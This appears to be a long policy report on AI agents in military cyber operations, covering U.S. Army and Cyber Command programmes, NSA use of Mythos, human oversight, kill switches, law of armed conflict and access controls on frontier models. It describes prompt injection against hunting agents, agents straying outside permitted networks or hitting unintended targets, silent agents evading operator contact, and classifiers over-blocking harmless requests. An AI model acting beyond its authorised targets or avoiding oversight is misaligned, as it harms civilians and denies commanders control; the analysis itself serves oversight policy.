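Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) quotes the budget documents on what the requested money would buy. Part of it is for software that sorts large collections of intelligence and tracks adversaries. For offence, the command wants AI to help identify targets, draft plans and work out which systems a mission depends on. For defence, it wants faster analysis of malicious software, including any its teams find on "hunt forward" missions, in which they search a partner country's networks with its consent. The rest would pay for testing, training, language models on classified networks and software for running agents.

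The offensive funding is for preparing attacks, and none of these descriptions mentions an agent that breaks into a network by itself. The stated aim is to increase "operational throughput", meaning that the same staff could prepare more operations. This would affect oversight even if people keep control of every attack, because commanders and lawyers would have more plans to review and less time for each.

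The command expects its requests to fall to $124 million in fiscal 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. It may be planning to build shared infrastructure once and pay the running costs from other budgets. The $138 million is only about 3.5% of the nearly $4 billion that the command's head, General Joshua Rudd, says it controls. That figure also excludes what the individual services and the NSA spend on AI.

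General Joshua M. Rudd told the Senate that AI already helps with collection, detection, exploitation, manoeuvre, and command and control, and that many pilot projects were having "operational impacts today" (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). Exploitation and manoeuvre probably include work inside other countries' networks, but Rudd gave no examples.

Brigadier General Reid Novotny became the command's first chief AI officer in November 2025, and Rear Admiral Ronzelle Green replaced Novotny in September 2026. Matishak quoted an unnamed command official as saying that everyone was doing their own "home brew" AI, and other anonymous sources wanted Green to bring the projects together. If the work is that scattered, the command may struggle to apply one set of limits to all its AI agents, because it would first need to know what each unit is running.

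### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command, the Army's contribution to Cyber Command, has described its agents in more detail. In August 2026 its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that a team of about ten soldiers and civilians had been building them since April. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported that this team, Task Force Lexington, had taken about 45 days to create and train agents that imitate how people work.

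Each agent gets a job that a person in the cyber force already does. Some work as software developers or data engineers. Others work as host analysts, who examine individual computers, or as exploitation analysts, who in human teams look for ways into a target's systems. Each agent also has a qualification record, like a soldier's. It trains in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from real systems, and then carries out a mission while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, the team corrects and retrains it.

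By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the defence department's network every day, and other agents that attacked the command's own systems to test them. In October Eubank said the task force had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made of agents. These teams, normally made up of people, help to secure and defend military networks. The task force was still some way from having a team that works without people. Mitchell (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that it had built the agents for the various roles and was training them in a sandbox before gradually letting them onto the Army's network.

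Agents therefore do the searching and analysis, and smaller jobs such as drafting situation reports. People decide which risks to accept, check the agents' work and retrain the agents. A governance board in the command decides whether an agent may do a particular task unsupervised. Eubank said in October that all work still had a human in the loop (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

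A human "in the loop" usually approves an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches and can step in. Eubank said in August that people were "in and on the loop", according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). The difference is large at the speeds Eubank claims. Ceder reported that teams of agents check in with their human team daily, and that one agent did in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. Such an agent could do about three months of human work between check-ins. If people also watch the agents continuously, as some of Eubank's remarks suggest, the daily meeting matters less, but a person can't read three months of work in a day.

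The command also plans to loosen its controls. Eubank said it would base the agents' limits on what human operators have learned, then reduce those limits step by step as the agents improve. In April he told reporters that the Army would fall further behind if AI merely assisted people, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Human approval of everything is therefore a stage in the plan, and may not last long. Eubank says none of the agents has strayed yet. That is encouraging, but it would be more useful to know how many mistakes the agents made and how long people took to notice them.

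### Agents that would act by themselves

Project Griffin would give defensive agents more freedom. Its agents would take in data from the Army's network sensors and automatically carry out countermeasures through existing security software. Harper (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, reported that the Army's call for bids requires a way for administrators to set how confident the system must be before it takes a given kind of action. It also requires a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, an undo function, and a complete record of what the agents did. More than 100 companies applied, and by October the Army had chosen two.

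These requirements are sensible, although the kill switch only helps if somebody notices the problem in time. An undo function can restore a blocked account, but a unit whose supply system was down for an hour has still lost that time.

The Army is also considering how much freedom agents should have in a war. It held an exercise in which an adversary launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once, and technology companies helped to plan the defence. Afterwards officials discussed a "risk continuum", a policy that would require more or less human involvement depending on the situation, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Waiting for approval does more harm when attacks arrive by the thousand. But wartime is also when a mistaken shutdown does the most damage and when an enemy tries hardest to deceive the agents. An agent that had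 only worked under supervision in peacetime would first act independently in these conditions.

The clearest evidence of plans for autonomous attack comes from leaked documents that Army Cyber Command had circulated to potential contractors for ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme mainly for offensive missions. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the documents describe agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and to identify and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently, or deleting them. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a halt to AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already attacked unintended targets.

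Cyber Command's official position sounds different. In April Novotny said the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Both accounts could be true if a person chose each target and approved each act of damage while the agent found its own way through the network. They would conflict if the agent also decided what to neutralise. "Autonomous" could describe either arrangement, and Congress should ask which is meant, because it isn't clear from the published parts of the documents.

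### The NSA and Mythos

The Army avoids commercial frontier models, but the NSA, which also spies on foreign networks, reportedly uses one of the strongest, Anthropic's Mythos. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic had sent about six engineers to help the agency use the model. At the time, the defence department was in a dispute with Anthropic and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

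Other outlets gave different impressions of how far this had gone. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) presents offensive use in its headline as already happening. *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report, says more cautiously that the engineers were helping with certain applications and that it was unclear whether the agency was using either them or the model in actual hacking. The cautious version is safer to rely on, because an agency could use Mythos to study a foreign program for flaws long before using it on a foreign network, and people might describe both as offensive work.

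There is better evidence for a test on the government's own systems, but accounts of the result differ. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named Rudd as the source. Twelve days later an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the test together. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

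The official described finding a vulnerability, while Warner described a system that had already been breached. The difference matters because a known flaw cannot always be exploited. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview turned fewer than half of the known flaws into working exploits.

The official's account is more plausible as a description of the first few hours, but it is anonymous. It also leaves out where the model started and doesn't rule out that the model exploited the flaws later. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers presumably gave the model some access, and a model that starts inside a network has skipped the hardest part of an attack on a classified system. Warner's account comes from a named source, but it is second-hand, and a senator summarising a briefing could easily turn "found a way in" into "broke in". A short public statement of the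 starting access, the number of systems and the number of working exploits would resolve most of these questions without revealing the flaws.

### Britain, NATO and China

Cyber Shield, Britain's best-known plan for using AI agents in cyber operations, is defensive. The National Cyber Force reveals little about its individual missions, so outsiders can't easily judge what part AI plays in offensive operations. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to lead the defence of military networks and coordinate offensive work with the National Cyber Force.

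NATO has no offensive cyber force of its own. Members can offer to carry out cyber operations for the alliance while keeping control of them. If an AI agent took part in a cyberattack on NATO's behalf, it would therefore belong to one member and follow that member's rules, and the other allies might know little about how it worked. NATO's own cyber work is mainly defensive, and in 2024 its members agreed to set up a joint cyber defence centre in Belgium.

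China's armed forces have for years treated AI as central to future war. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2024 the People's Liberation Army dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare, and created a separate Cyberspace Force. Neither the white paper's statement nor the reorganisation shows how China's military cyber operators use AI today.

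American officials describe the threat confidently but give few specifics about the military's part in it. Rudd told the Senate that China had built a substantial cyber force with support from its domestic security and technology industries. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior cyber official, told Congress that "threat actors" in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI in their operations (Sutton, 2026, *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy*). She cited a February report by Google that hackers were using its Gemini model at every stage of an operation. But a threat actor in China might be a soldier, a civilian spy, a contractor or a criminal. There is much more detailed evidence of how such groups work from GTG-1002, the campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-backed group, but it doesn't establish whether the armed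 forces were involved either. Sutton and Rudd also had a reason to stress the danger, because they were presenting their own organisations' needs to Congress.

### The case for automation

Intruders can now spread through a network faster than people can approve a response, which is enough to justify some kind of automatic response. Sutton argues that the first countries to adopt AI will gain an advantage over those that follow quickly, but this is harder to show.

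Armed forces also have more data than people can read. The U.S. Army gathers data for network defence in a platform called Gabriel Nimbus, which also supports the monitoring of its own users, according to the Army's *Speed as a weapon*. Some planned uses of AI are modest. The Army's *Forging the Future* describes a pilot called PIXIEMIRROR that would compare classified signs of an attack with unclassified data, and another that would send each task to the right expert. Tools like these can save a lot of time while doing little harm when they fail.

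The Pentagon is also short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, or one post in ten (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). Rudd told the Senate that Cyber Command's forces meet their readiness standards but are too small for the threat. Sutton wants AI to take over lower-risk work so that people can concentrate on the most specialised skills.

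Each of these arguments supports automating some tasks, but they conflict with the promise of human oversight. Checking everything an agent does leaves few staff savings and loses much of its speed, while checking only a sample saves more staff and time but lets some errors through. In practice, the Army's governance board will have to decide task by task how much oversight to give up for speed.

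### Errors and manipulation

Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms on a large network. Suppose, hypothetically, that sensors record a million events a day, ten of which come from real intruders. An agent that catches 99% of the real ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones. If it disconnects a machine each time, it will cut off roughly a thousand uncompromised machines a day. Project Griffin requires adjustable confidence levels because of this problem. An agent could safely collect more information after any of these alarms, but it should need much stronger evidence to disconnect a machine.

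Agents may also do worse on a real network than in training. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, explains that many defensive agents learn by trial and error in simulations that give them complete information, whereas real defenders see only part of what is happening, often late. An agent trained this way may also need retraining for a network of a different size or layout. Agents built on language models are more flexible, but they must also cope with equipment and habits that no simulation included.

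The paper is less convincing on offence because it relies partly on older models that could not complete multi-stage attacks, and the Astra models' results on Zero Energy have made that evidence outdated. It is more convincing on military judgement. Dotterrer and colleagues note that no current benchmark measures whether an agent can weigh the risk of being identified, stay hidden through a long campaign, or decide that a secret tool is too valuable to expose. If a spy agency's AI agent fails conspicuously, the agency may lose access that took years to build and alert the other government.

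An enemy can also turn an agent against its owner. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them. Language models process their owner's instructions and the material they read as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between the two. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past 12 published defences with success rates above 90%.

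This is a particular problem for an agent that hunts intruders, because its job is to read files and records that an intruder may have written. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned in August that vulnerable agents moving through the network would leave it more exposed than before. At the exercise with technology companies, participants discussed how to lure and manipulate an enemy's agents, and an enemy can plan to do the same.

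### Dependence on suppliers

The three organisations deal differently with the risk of relying on one company. Eubank's command has avoided commercial frontier models because of the price of tokens and the lack of agreed rules for AI. Novotny said Cyber Command was building systems that can switch between models from any supplier, including open-weight models from China. The NSA appears to have relied more heavily on Anthropic, and parts of it lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

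All three approaches have drawbacks. The Army keeps control of its costs but gives up the models that did best on the hardest tests. Switching between models protects Cyber Command if a supplier withdraws or raises its prices, but requires more testing because an agent that was reliable with one model may behave differently with another. Using a Chinese open-weight model adds a security risk. Sutton warned Congress that someone could compromise a model at any point in its supply chain, starting with its training data, and a command that downloads a model has little control over how it was trained.

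Cyber Command's approach still looks the best of the three for an organisation that has the resources for the testing. It lets operators use the strongest model available and keep working if they lose access to it. But operators need to use the backup model regularly on real tasks, or nobody will know whether it works when the main one becomes unavailable.

### Loss of skill

Sutton's plan assumes that people will keep the specialised skills while AI takes the routine work, but specialists usually start with routine work. An analyst who has read thousands of dull records learns what normal looks like, and later needs that knowledge to notice when an agent has missed something. If agents take over the junior jobs, the armed forces may have good supervisors for a few years and then find it hard to replace them.

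New hiring tests could make dependence on AI harder to detect. Mark Gorak, who works on the Pentagon's cyber workforce, said in November that the department wants to test candidates on a cyber range, with AI to help them and a time limit they could not meet without it. This would be a fair test of the job as it will normally be done, but it would not test whether a candidate could recognise a wrong answer from the AI, or do the work if the model failed or the supplier cut off access. The department could test both cheaply by planting errors in some of the AI's answers and taking the model offline without warning in some exercises.

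## What rules bind a military that uses AI in cyber operations?

A military that uses AI agents in cyber operations must follow its own government's rules on who may approve an attack and, in wartime, the law of armed conflict. Few rules written specifically for AI apply to it. The main American policy on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, and the AI laws of Europe and California leave out most military uses.

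### The gap in American weapons policy

The US defence department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves once a person has activated them. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), had a similar exclusion. One likely reason is that cyber operations already had their own approval process.

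The 2023 text may be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. It is unclear from public reporting whether the department has issued the new version. The memorandum contains no instruction on the cyber exclusion. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described an argument in Washington about whether the safeguards are adequate for using AI to drop bombs, so cyber agents may have received little attention.

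Under the 2023 text, a cyber agent does not have to go through the two rounds of senior review required for most autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve those weapons before formal development starts. Before the forces can use them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve them again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, points out that these reviews are in addition to the checks that all weapons go through.

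The directive also requires new approval for an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. This would matter a great deal for cyber agents, because Cyber Command wants to be able to switch between models from different suppliers. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask a person, and an agent moving through a network needs such a limit at least as much as a missile does.

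But deleting the exclusion might change less than it seems. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are separately exempt from senior review, and an agent that shuts down a server arguably fits that description. The department would still have to decide which cyber agents are dangerous enough to need senior review, such as those that can spread by themselves.

Cyber agents face other checks. Department policy requires lawyers to review new weapons, and the Air Force's rules for these reviews explicitly cover cyber capabilities. The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI also apply. One requires that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The June memorandum ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, so stricter rules for cyber agents could exist in secret.

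The memorandum holds commanders accountable only for obligations such as protecting free speech and Americans' privacy, so it would not help a foreign hospital that an American agent had damaged. EPIC dismissed even the civil liberties promises as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Directive 3000.09 binds only the defence department, so it does not cover the CIA (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

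Congress could write its own rules. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would regulate autonomous weapons and military AI, with an emphasis on human judgement (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### Who approves an American cyberattack

The president can order a cyber operation or delegate the decision. Under a 2012 directive from President Obama, operations with significant consequences needed the president's own approval, usually after long discussions among departments. In 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, which lets the president give the defence secretary defined authority over time-sensitive military operations. The Biden administration reportedly revised the memorandum in 2022. Its terms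 are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it sets any conditions on AI agents.

The rules depend on whether an operation counts as military or intelligence work. Military operations come under title 10 of the US Code, and the armed services committees of Congress oversee them. Intelligence collection, such as the NSA's spying, comes mainly under title 50 and the intelligence committees. Covert action, in which the government influences events abroad while hiding its role, has stricter rules. The president must sign a written finding that it is necessary and report it to the intelligence committees. In 2018 Congress declared that secret military cyber operations are a traditional military activity, which generally exempts them from the covert action rules.

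An AI agent could cross from one category to another very quickly. It might spend an hour copying files from a machine and then disable it in a second. A human team can pause to check that it has the authority for the next step, but someone has to build that pause into an agent. Because one person runs both the NSA and Cyber Command, getting the second authority may be quick. But if the agent acted without it, nobody outside that person's command may notice.

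Congress mostly learns about military cyber operations afterwards. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive" operation. An operation counts as sensitive if, for example, it targets a country that the United States is not openly fighting and carries a medium or high risk of retaliation or side effects. The secretary must also report the use of a cyber weapon within 48 hours and brief the committees every quarter. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed on the Zero Energy range, an agent could finish three more such operations before the notice about the first was due.

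### One approval for many decisions

A commander who sends a human team into an enemy network approves a target, an intended effect and some limits, and leaves most of the methods to the team. This works because the team has a good idea of what the commander would refuse, and checks with the commander when it finds something unexpected. An AI agent may lack that understanding, or may not recognise that anything unexpected has happened.

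Drones raise a similar problem. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a commander who approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks, or whether the commander would be responsible if it broke the law while doing so. Something like this could easily happen on a network. An enemy might move its logistics software to a backup server rented from a commercial company, and the agent would have to decide whether that was still the approved target.

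The value of a commander's approval therefore depends on how specific it is. An order to "disrupt enemy logistics" leaves nearly every legal judgement to the agent. A better order would name the networks the agent may enter, the effect it may cause and when it must stop. It would also list discoveries that require the agent to wait for a person to decide, such as signs of a medical system. The commander would then keep the most important decisions, although the agent would still have to recognise a medical system.

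Commanders who approve operations one at a time can also miss the cumulative risk. Suppose an agent strays outside its permitted networks in 3 of 200 rehearsals, or 1.5%. A commander might reasonably accept that risk for one important target. But if commanders approve 40 such operations in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that an agent strays in at least one is 1 − 0.985^40, or about 45%. Cyber Command wants AI to help the same staff prepare more operations, so someone needs to be responsible for the total risk.

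### How Britain does it

In Britain, ministers approve operations of this kind. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, the foreign secretary can authorise GCHQ or MI6 to do things abroad that would otherwise break British law. An authorisation can cover a single act or every act in a specified operation. The defence secretary approves purely military operations in an armed conflict.

Some operations that break into equipment to obtain information also need a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister issues the warrant, but a serving or retired senior judge has to approve it first. American military cyber operations have no equivalent. However, the judge's approval covers only obtaining information, so an operation that damages a foreign network may get less independent scrutiny in advance than the spying that made it possible.

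The Ministry of Defence also has an AI policy that covers all its work, so it applies more widely than Directive 3000.09. It requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. This is about as vague as the American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Tan notes has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the American standard was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable for a general policy, but someone still has to set the level for each kind of agent.

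### State exemptions in civil AI law

Civilian AI laws might seem an obvious way to fill these gaps, but the main ones largely exempt the armed forces.

| Law | What it leaves out | What it still covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Systems that also have civilian or police uses |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024), Article 3 | National defence; countries may also leave out activities that protect national security | Other public uses of AI |
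| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risks from lawful activity of the federal government | Other catastrophic risks from a developer's models |

These exemptions have limits. If a police force starts using a system built for a defence ministry, the AI Act applies to that use. Countries that leave national security activities out of the Council of Europe convention are still expected to conduct them in line with international law, including human rights law. SB 53's exclusion is part of its definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what the largest AI developers have to plan for. A developer can therefore leave out the risk that its model causes a disaster during a lawful American cyberattack but, as the law is written, not during a British one.

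There are good reasons for some exemption. A published risk assessment of a cyber weapon could show an enemy how to block it. Lawmakers also had limited freedom to cover the military, since the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and an American state has little power to regulate the federal armed forces. Supporters can add that ministers, legislatures, inspectors and military lawyers already oversee military AI.

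That oversight has to work, though. A congressional watchdog surveyed Pentagon AI projects, including weapons for target recognition, and reported in October 2026 that they don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Supporters of the exemptions could reply that an official body did find the problem, but the main consequence for the Pentagon so far is a critical report, whereas a company that breaks the AI Act can be liable for a large fine.

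Because of the exemptions, the AI Act has no requirements for an agent built solely to disable an enemy's power stations, even though it requires a shop to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish an assessment of such an agent, but it doesn't justify skipping the assessment, because an inspector or a parliamentary committee with security clearance could read it.

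### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations during a war, whether or not they use AI. Most of the relevant rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. This is harder for an AI agent than for an artillery shell, because a new model, new tools or an unfamiliar network can change how the agent behaves. A review done in March is weak evidence about an updated agent used in September. Military commands need to repeat the review after substantial changes, much as the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires for other autonomous weapons.

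Three further rules govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives and prohibits weapons that they can't direct at one. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing methods that reduce civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. An AI agent that stays silent to avoid detection makes that difficult, because its commander may not know what it has found or be able to stop it.

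Most of the rules above apply only to attacks, which the protocol defines as "acts of violence". Most lawyers agree that a cyber operation counts as an attack if its planners can expect it to injure people or damage objects, but they disagree about one that only stops a computer from working. If an operation isn't an attack, the military still has a general duty to take care to spare civilians.

States and legal experts also disagree about whether data counts as an "object". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by a group of legal experts, reports that most of them thought it did not, because data is intangible. On that view, wiping a town's tax records would not by itself violate the ban on attacking civilian objects. Israel also holds that only tangible things are objects, while France considers civilian content such as bank and medical records protected. The French view seems better,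 since burning the same records on paper would clearly be illegal.

Most state cyber operations happen outside armed conflict, where the law of armed conflict doesn't apply. Countries still may not use force against each other or coerce each other in their internal affairs, and voluntary UN norms discourage attacks on critical infrastructure. Countries disagree about lesser intrusions. France holds that breaking into its networks can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has argued since 2018 that no separate sovereignty rule exists for cyber operations. International law does not generally prohibit spying. A country that uses an AI agent to break into another country's networks in peacetime could therefore consider the intrusion lawful while the target considers it unlawful.

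### An invented case: the hospital supplier

Suppose a country at war has its cyber command send an AI agent to disable a server that schedules fuel and ammunition deliveries for the enemy army. Its commander approves a 48-hour shutdown. The agent gets in through the account of a software company that maintains the server. That account also gives access to the systems of the company's other customers, including a firm that delivers oxygen and dialysis supplies to hospitals. The agent mistakes the firm's server for the army's backup and wipes both servers. Deliveries to hospitals stop for four days, and three patients die.

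The army's server is a military objective, so the planned attack was probably lawful. The supplier's server is civilian, so attacking it deliberately would have been illegal. But the agent attacked it by mistake, and the law generally judges a commander by what was reasonable to believe at the time. If tests had shown that the agent could not reliably tell military systems from civilian ones, sending it into a shared system could have been indiscriminate from the start.

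Wiping the second server would count as an attack on almost any view if planners could have foreseen the deaths. If the firm had only lost its delivery records for a few hours, the answer would depend on how the disputes about data and loss of function are resolved.

Proportionality also depends on what the planners expected. If they knew that the account gave access to other customers' systems, they should have weighed the possible harm to those customers against the value of delaying the army's deliveries. If they had no way of knowing, the deaths would not make the attack disproportionate in hindsight.

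The commander's most likely breach is a failure to take precautions. The planners could probably have found out who else used the software company. They could have barred the agent from every network except the army's and required it to ask before wiping anything it had not been sent to disable. If these steps were feasible and the planners took none of them, they broke the law even if nobody wanted to harm a civilian.

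It is less clear whether the supplier shares hospitals' special protection. The protocol protects medical units, including their depots and stores, only if they serve exclusively medical purposes. A commercial firm that also delivers oxygen to welders might not qualify, even though patients depend on it just as much.

If the two countries were at peace, three deaths could make the operation an unlawful use of force. Even the planned shutdown of the army's server might violate the other country's sovereignty, depending on which government's view of that rule is right.

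### Who is responsible

The attacking country is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. It remains responsible when they use an AI agent, even if no person chose the supplier as a target. But it owes compensation only if it broke a rule. If it took all feasible precautions and could not have foreseen that the attack would spread, the patients' families may have no claim. They would also struggle to sue. American law, for example, bars most negligence claims against the government that arise abroad or from wartime combat.

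Holding an individual responsible is harder. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and nobody in this case meant to hit a civilian firm. Commanders can also be criminally responsible if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but an AI agent is not a subordinate in this sense and can't commit a crime. A commander who ignored warnings from tests, or an officer who approved the agent without adequate testing, could still face military discipline. But if the developer, the unit that built the agent, the lawyer and the commander each made a small error, it may be impossible to show that any one of them was seriously at fault.

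Lawyers also haven't settled how to treat the agent's mistake. The law can excuse a commander who honestly and reasonably mistook a civilian building for a military one, but here the commander formed no belief about the supplier. A sensible test would be whether it was reasonable for the commander to trust the agent with that decision, given how it had performed in tests on similar networks. This would give commanders a strong reason to demand good evidence before approving an operation.

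Applying the test would require records of the agent's inputs and actions, like those the Army wants from its defensive agents in Project Griffin. Without them, the attacking country could not establish whether the agent had misidentified the server or followed a careless instruction. If the attacking country keeps the records secret, the other country may reasonably suspect that the strike on the supplier was deliberate.

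### Proposed safeguards

In *When AI Runs the Operations*, published by Just Security, researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose rules for far more capable agents that could run operations which now take tens of experienced hackers several months. They think such agents have too much military value for states to accept a ban, so they don't propose one.

The researchers propose that high-risk offensive operations with AI agents require executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment, much as covert action does in the United States. The assessment would have to show that the technical safeguards work well enough and that the operation is legal. The researchers also want built-in monitoring that detects tampering with an agent, reliable ways to shut it down, oversight by legislators, and protected channels through which staff can report strange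 behaviour. Where an agent could destroy physical systems, a person should watch it and be able to override it immediately.

The documented assessment is probably the most useful of these. Officials would have to write down what they knew about the agent before they used it, and investigators could later use that record to judge whether trusting the agent had been reasonable. In the invented case, officials doing a good assessment would have asked which other systems the software company's account could open.

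Senior approval is worth less without such detail. A president or minister can take political responsibility for an operation, but can't personally judge whether an agent will recognise a hospital supplier. Covert action is an imperfect model because a single presidential finding can cover a broad programme for years. To avoid this, each agent's authorisation should expire after a fixed time, and a substantial change to the agent's model or targets should require a new authorisation.

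The requirement for human supervision conflicts with how spies and soldiers want to use AI agents. An agent that reports back constantly is easier to detect, so operators have a reason to let it work without communicating. Applied strictly, the rule would prohibit using agents this way in any mission that could cause physical destruction. Armed forces would lose some options but would also avoid the operations that are hardest to stop after a mistake.

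If an agency decides whether its own operations are high-risk, it has a reason to call the risk low. Fixed criteria would be harder to evade. For example, an operation could automatically require senior approval if the AI agent can copy itself to new machines, can reach civilian networks or will be out of contact with its operators. The White House promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to "rapidly adopt" AI agents for defence and disruption, and officials may object that extra approvals would slow adoption. The delay would matter in an emergency, but many offensive operations take months to prepare, leaving enough time to write and check a risk assessment.

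## Who decides who may use the most capable models?

In practice, a few companies and the US government decide who may use the most capable AI models, and during 2026 they mostly decided case by case. A developer can choose its customers. The government can stop buying from a developer, ask to examine a model before its release, or forbid the developer to supply it to foreigners. None of these measures can take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

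| Means of control | Case in 2026 | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses its customers | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Mythos 5 goes to selected partners on 9 June |
| The military drops a supplier | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a "supply chain risk" | Label on 3 March, appeal lost on 25 September |
| The government examines models before release | Executive Order 14409 | Signed on 2 June |
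| The government forbids supply | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed on 12 June, lifted on 30 June |

### Project Glasswing and differential access

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for giving trusted defenders its strongest cyber models. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

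This approach is an example of differential access, which means giving defenders a capability before everyone else or in a stronger form. A browser maker with Mythos 5 can look for flaws in its own product and fix them before attackers have a model that could find the same ones.

The head start is short, though. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models catch up in four to seven months. Suppose, for illustration, that the partners need two months to find the worst flaws in a program, its maker needs another month to write and test the patches, and hospitals need two more to install them. If the next open-weight model arrived after four months, some hospitals would still be exposed. Early access for software makers therefore achieves little if their customers patch late.

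Differential access also lets a company decide whom to protect first. Starting with the largest software suppliers makes sense, because their patches reach the most users. But a security firm outside the programme can't test its products against the model, while its competitors inside can, and its customers may soon face attackers with equally capable models. A larger programme would be fairer, but each new partner adds employees who could misuse the model and accounts that attackers could steal.

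With Fable 5, Anthropic screens requests rather than customers. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous, which then go to an older model, Opus 4.8. But a request to find flaws in a piece of code looks much the same whether or not the person asking owns the code, so Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This makes Fable 5 less useful to defenders without access to Mythos 5, who include most of the organisations that struggle to keep up with attackers.

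### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

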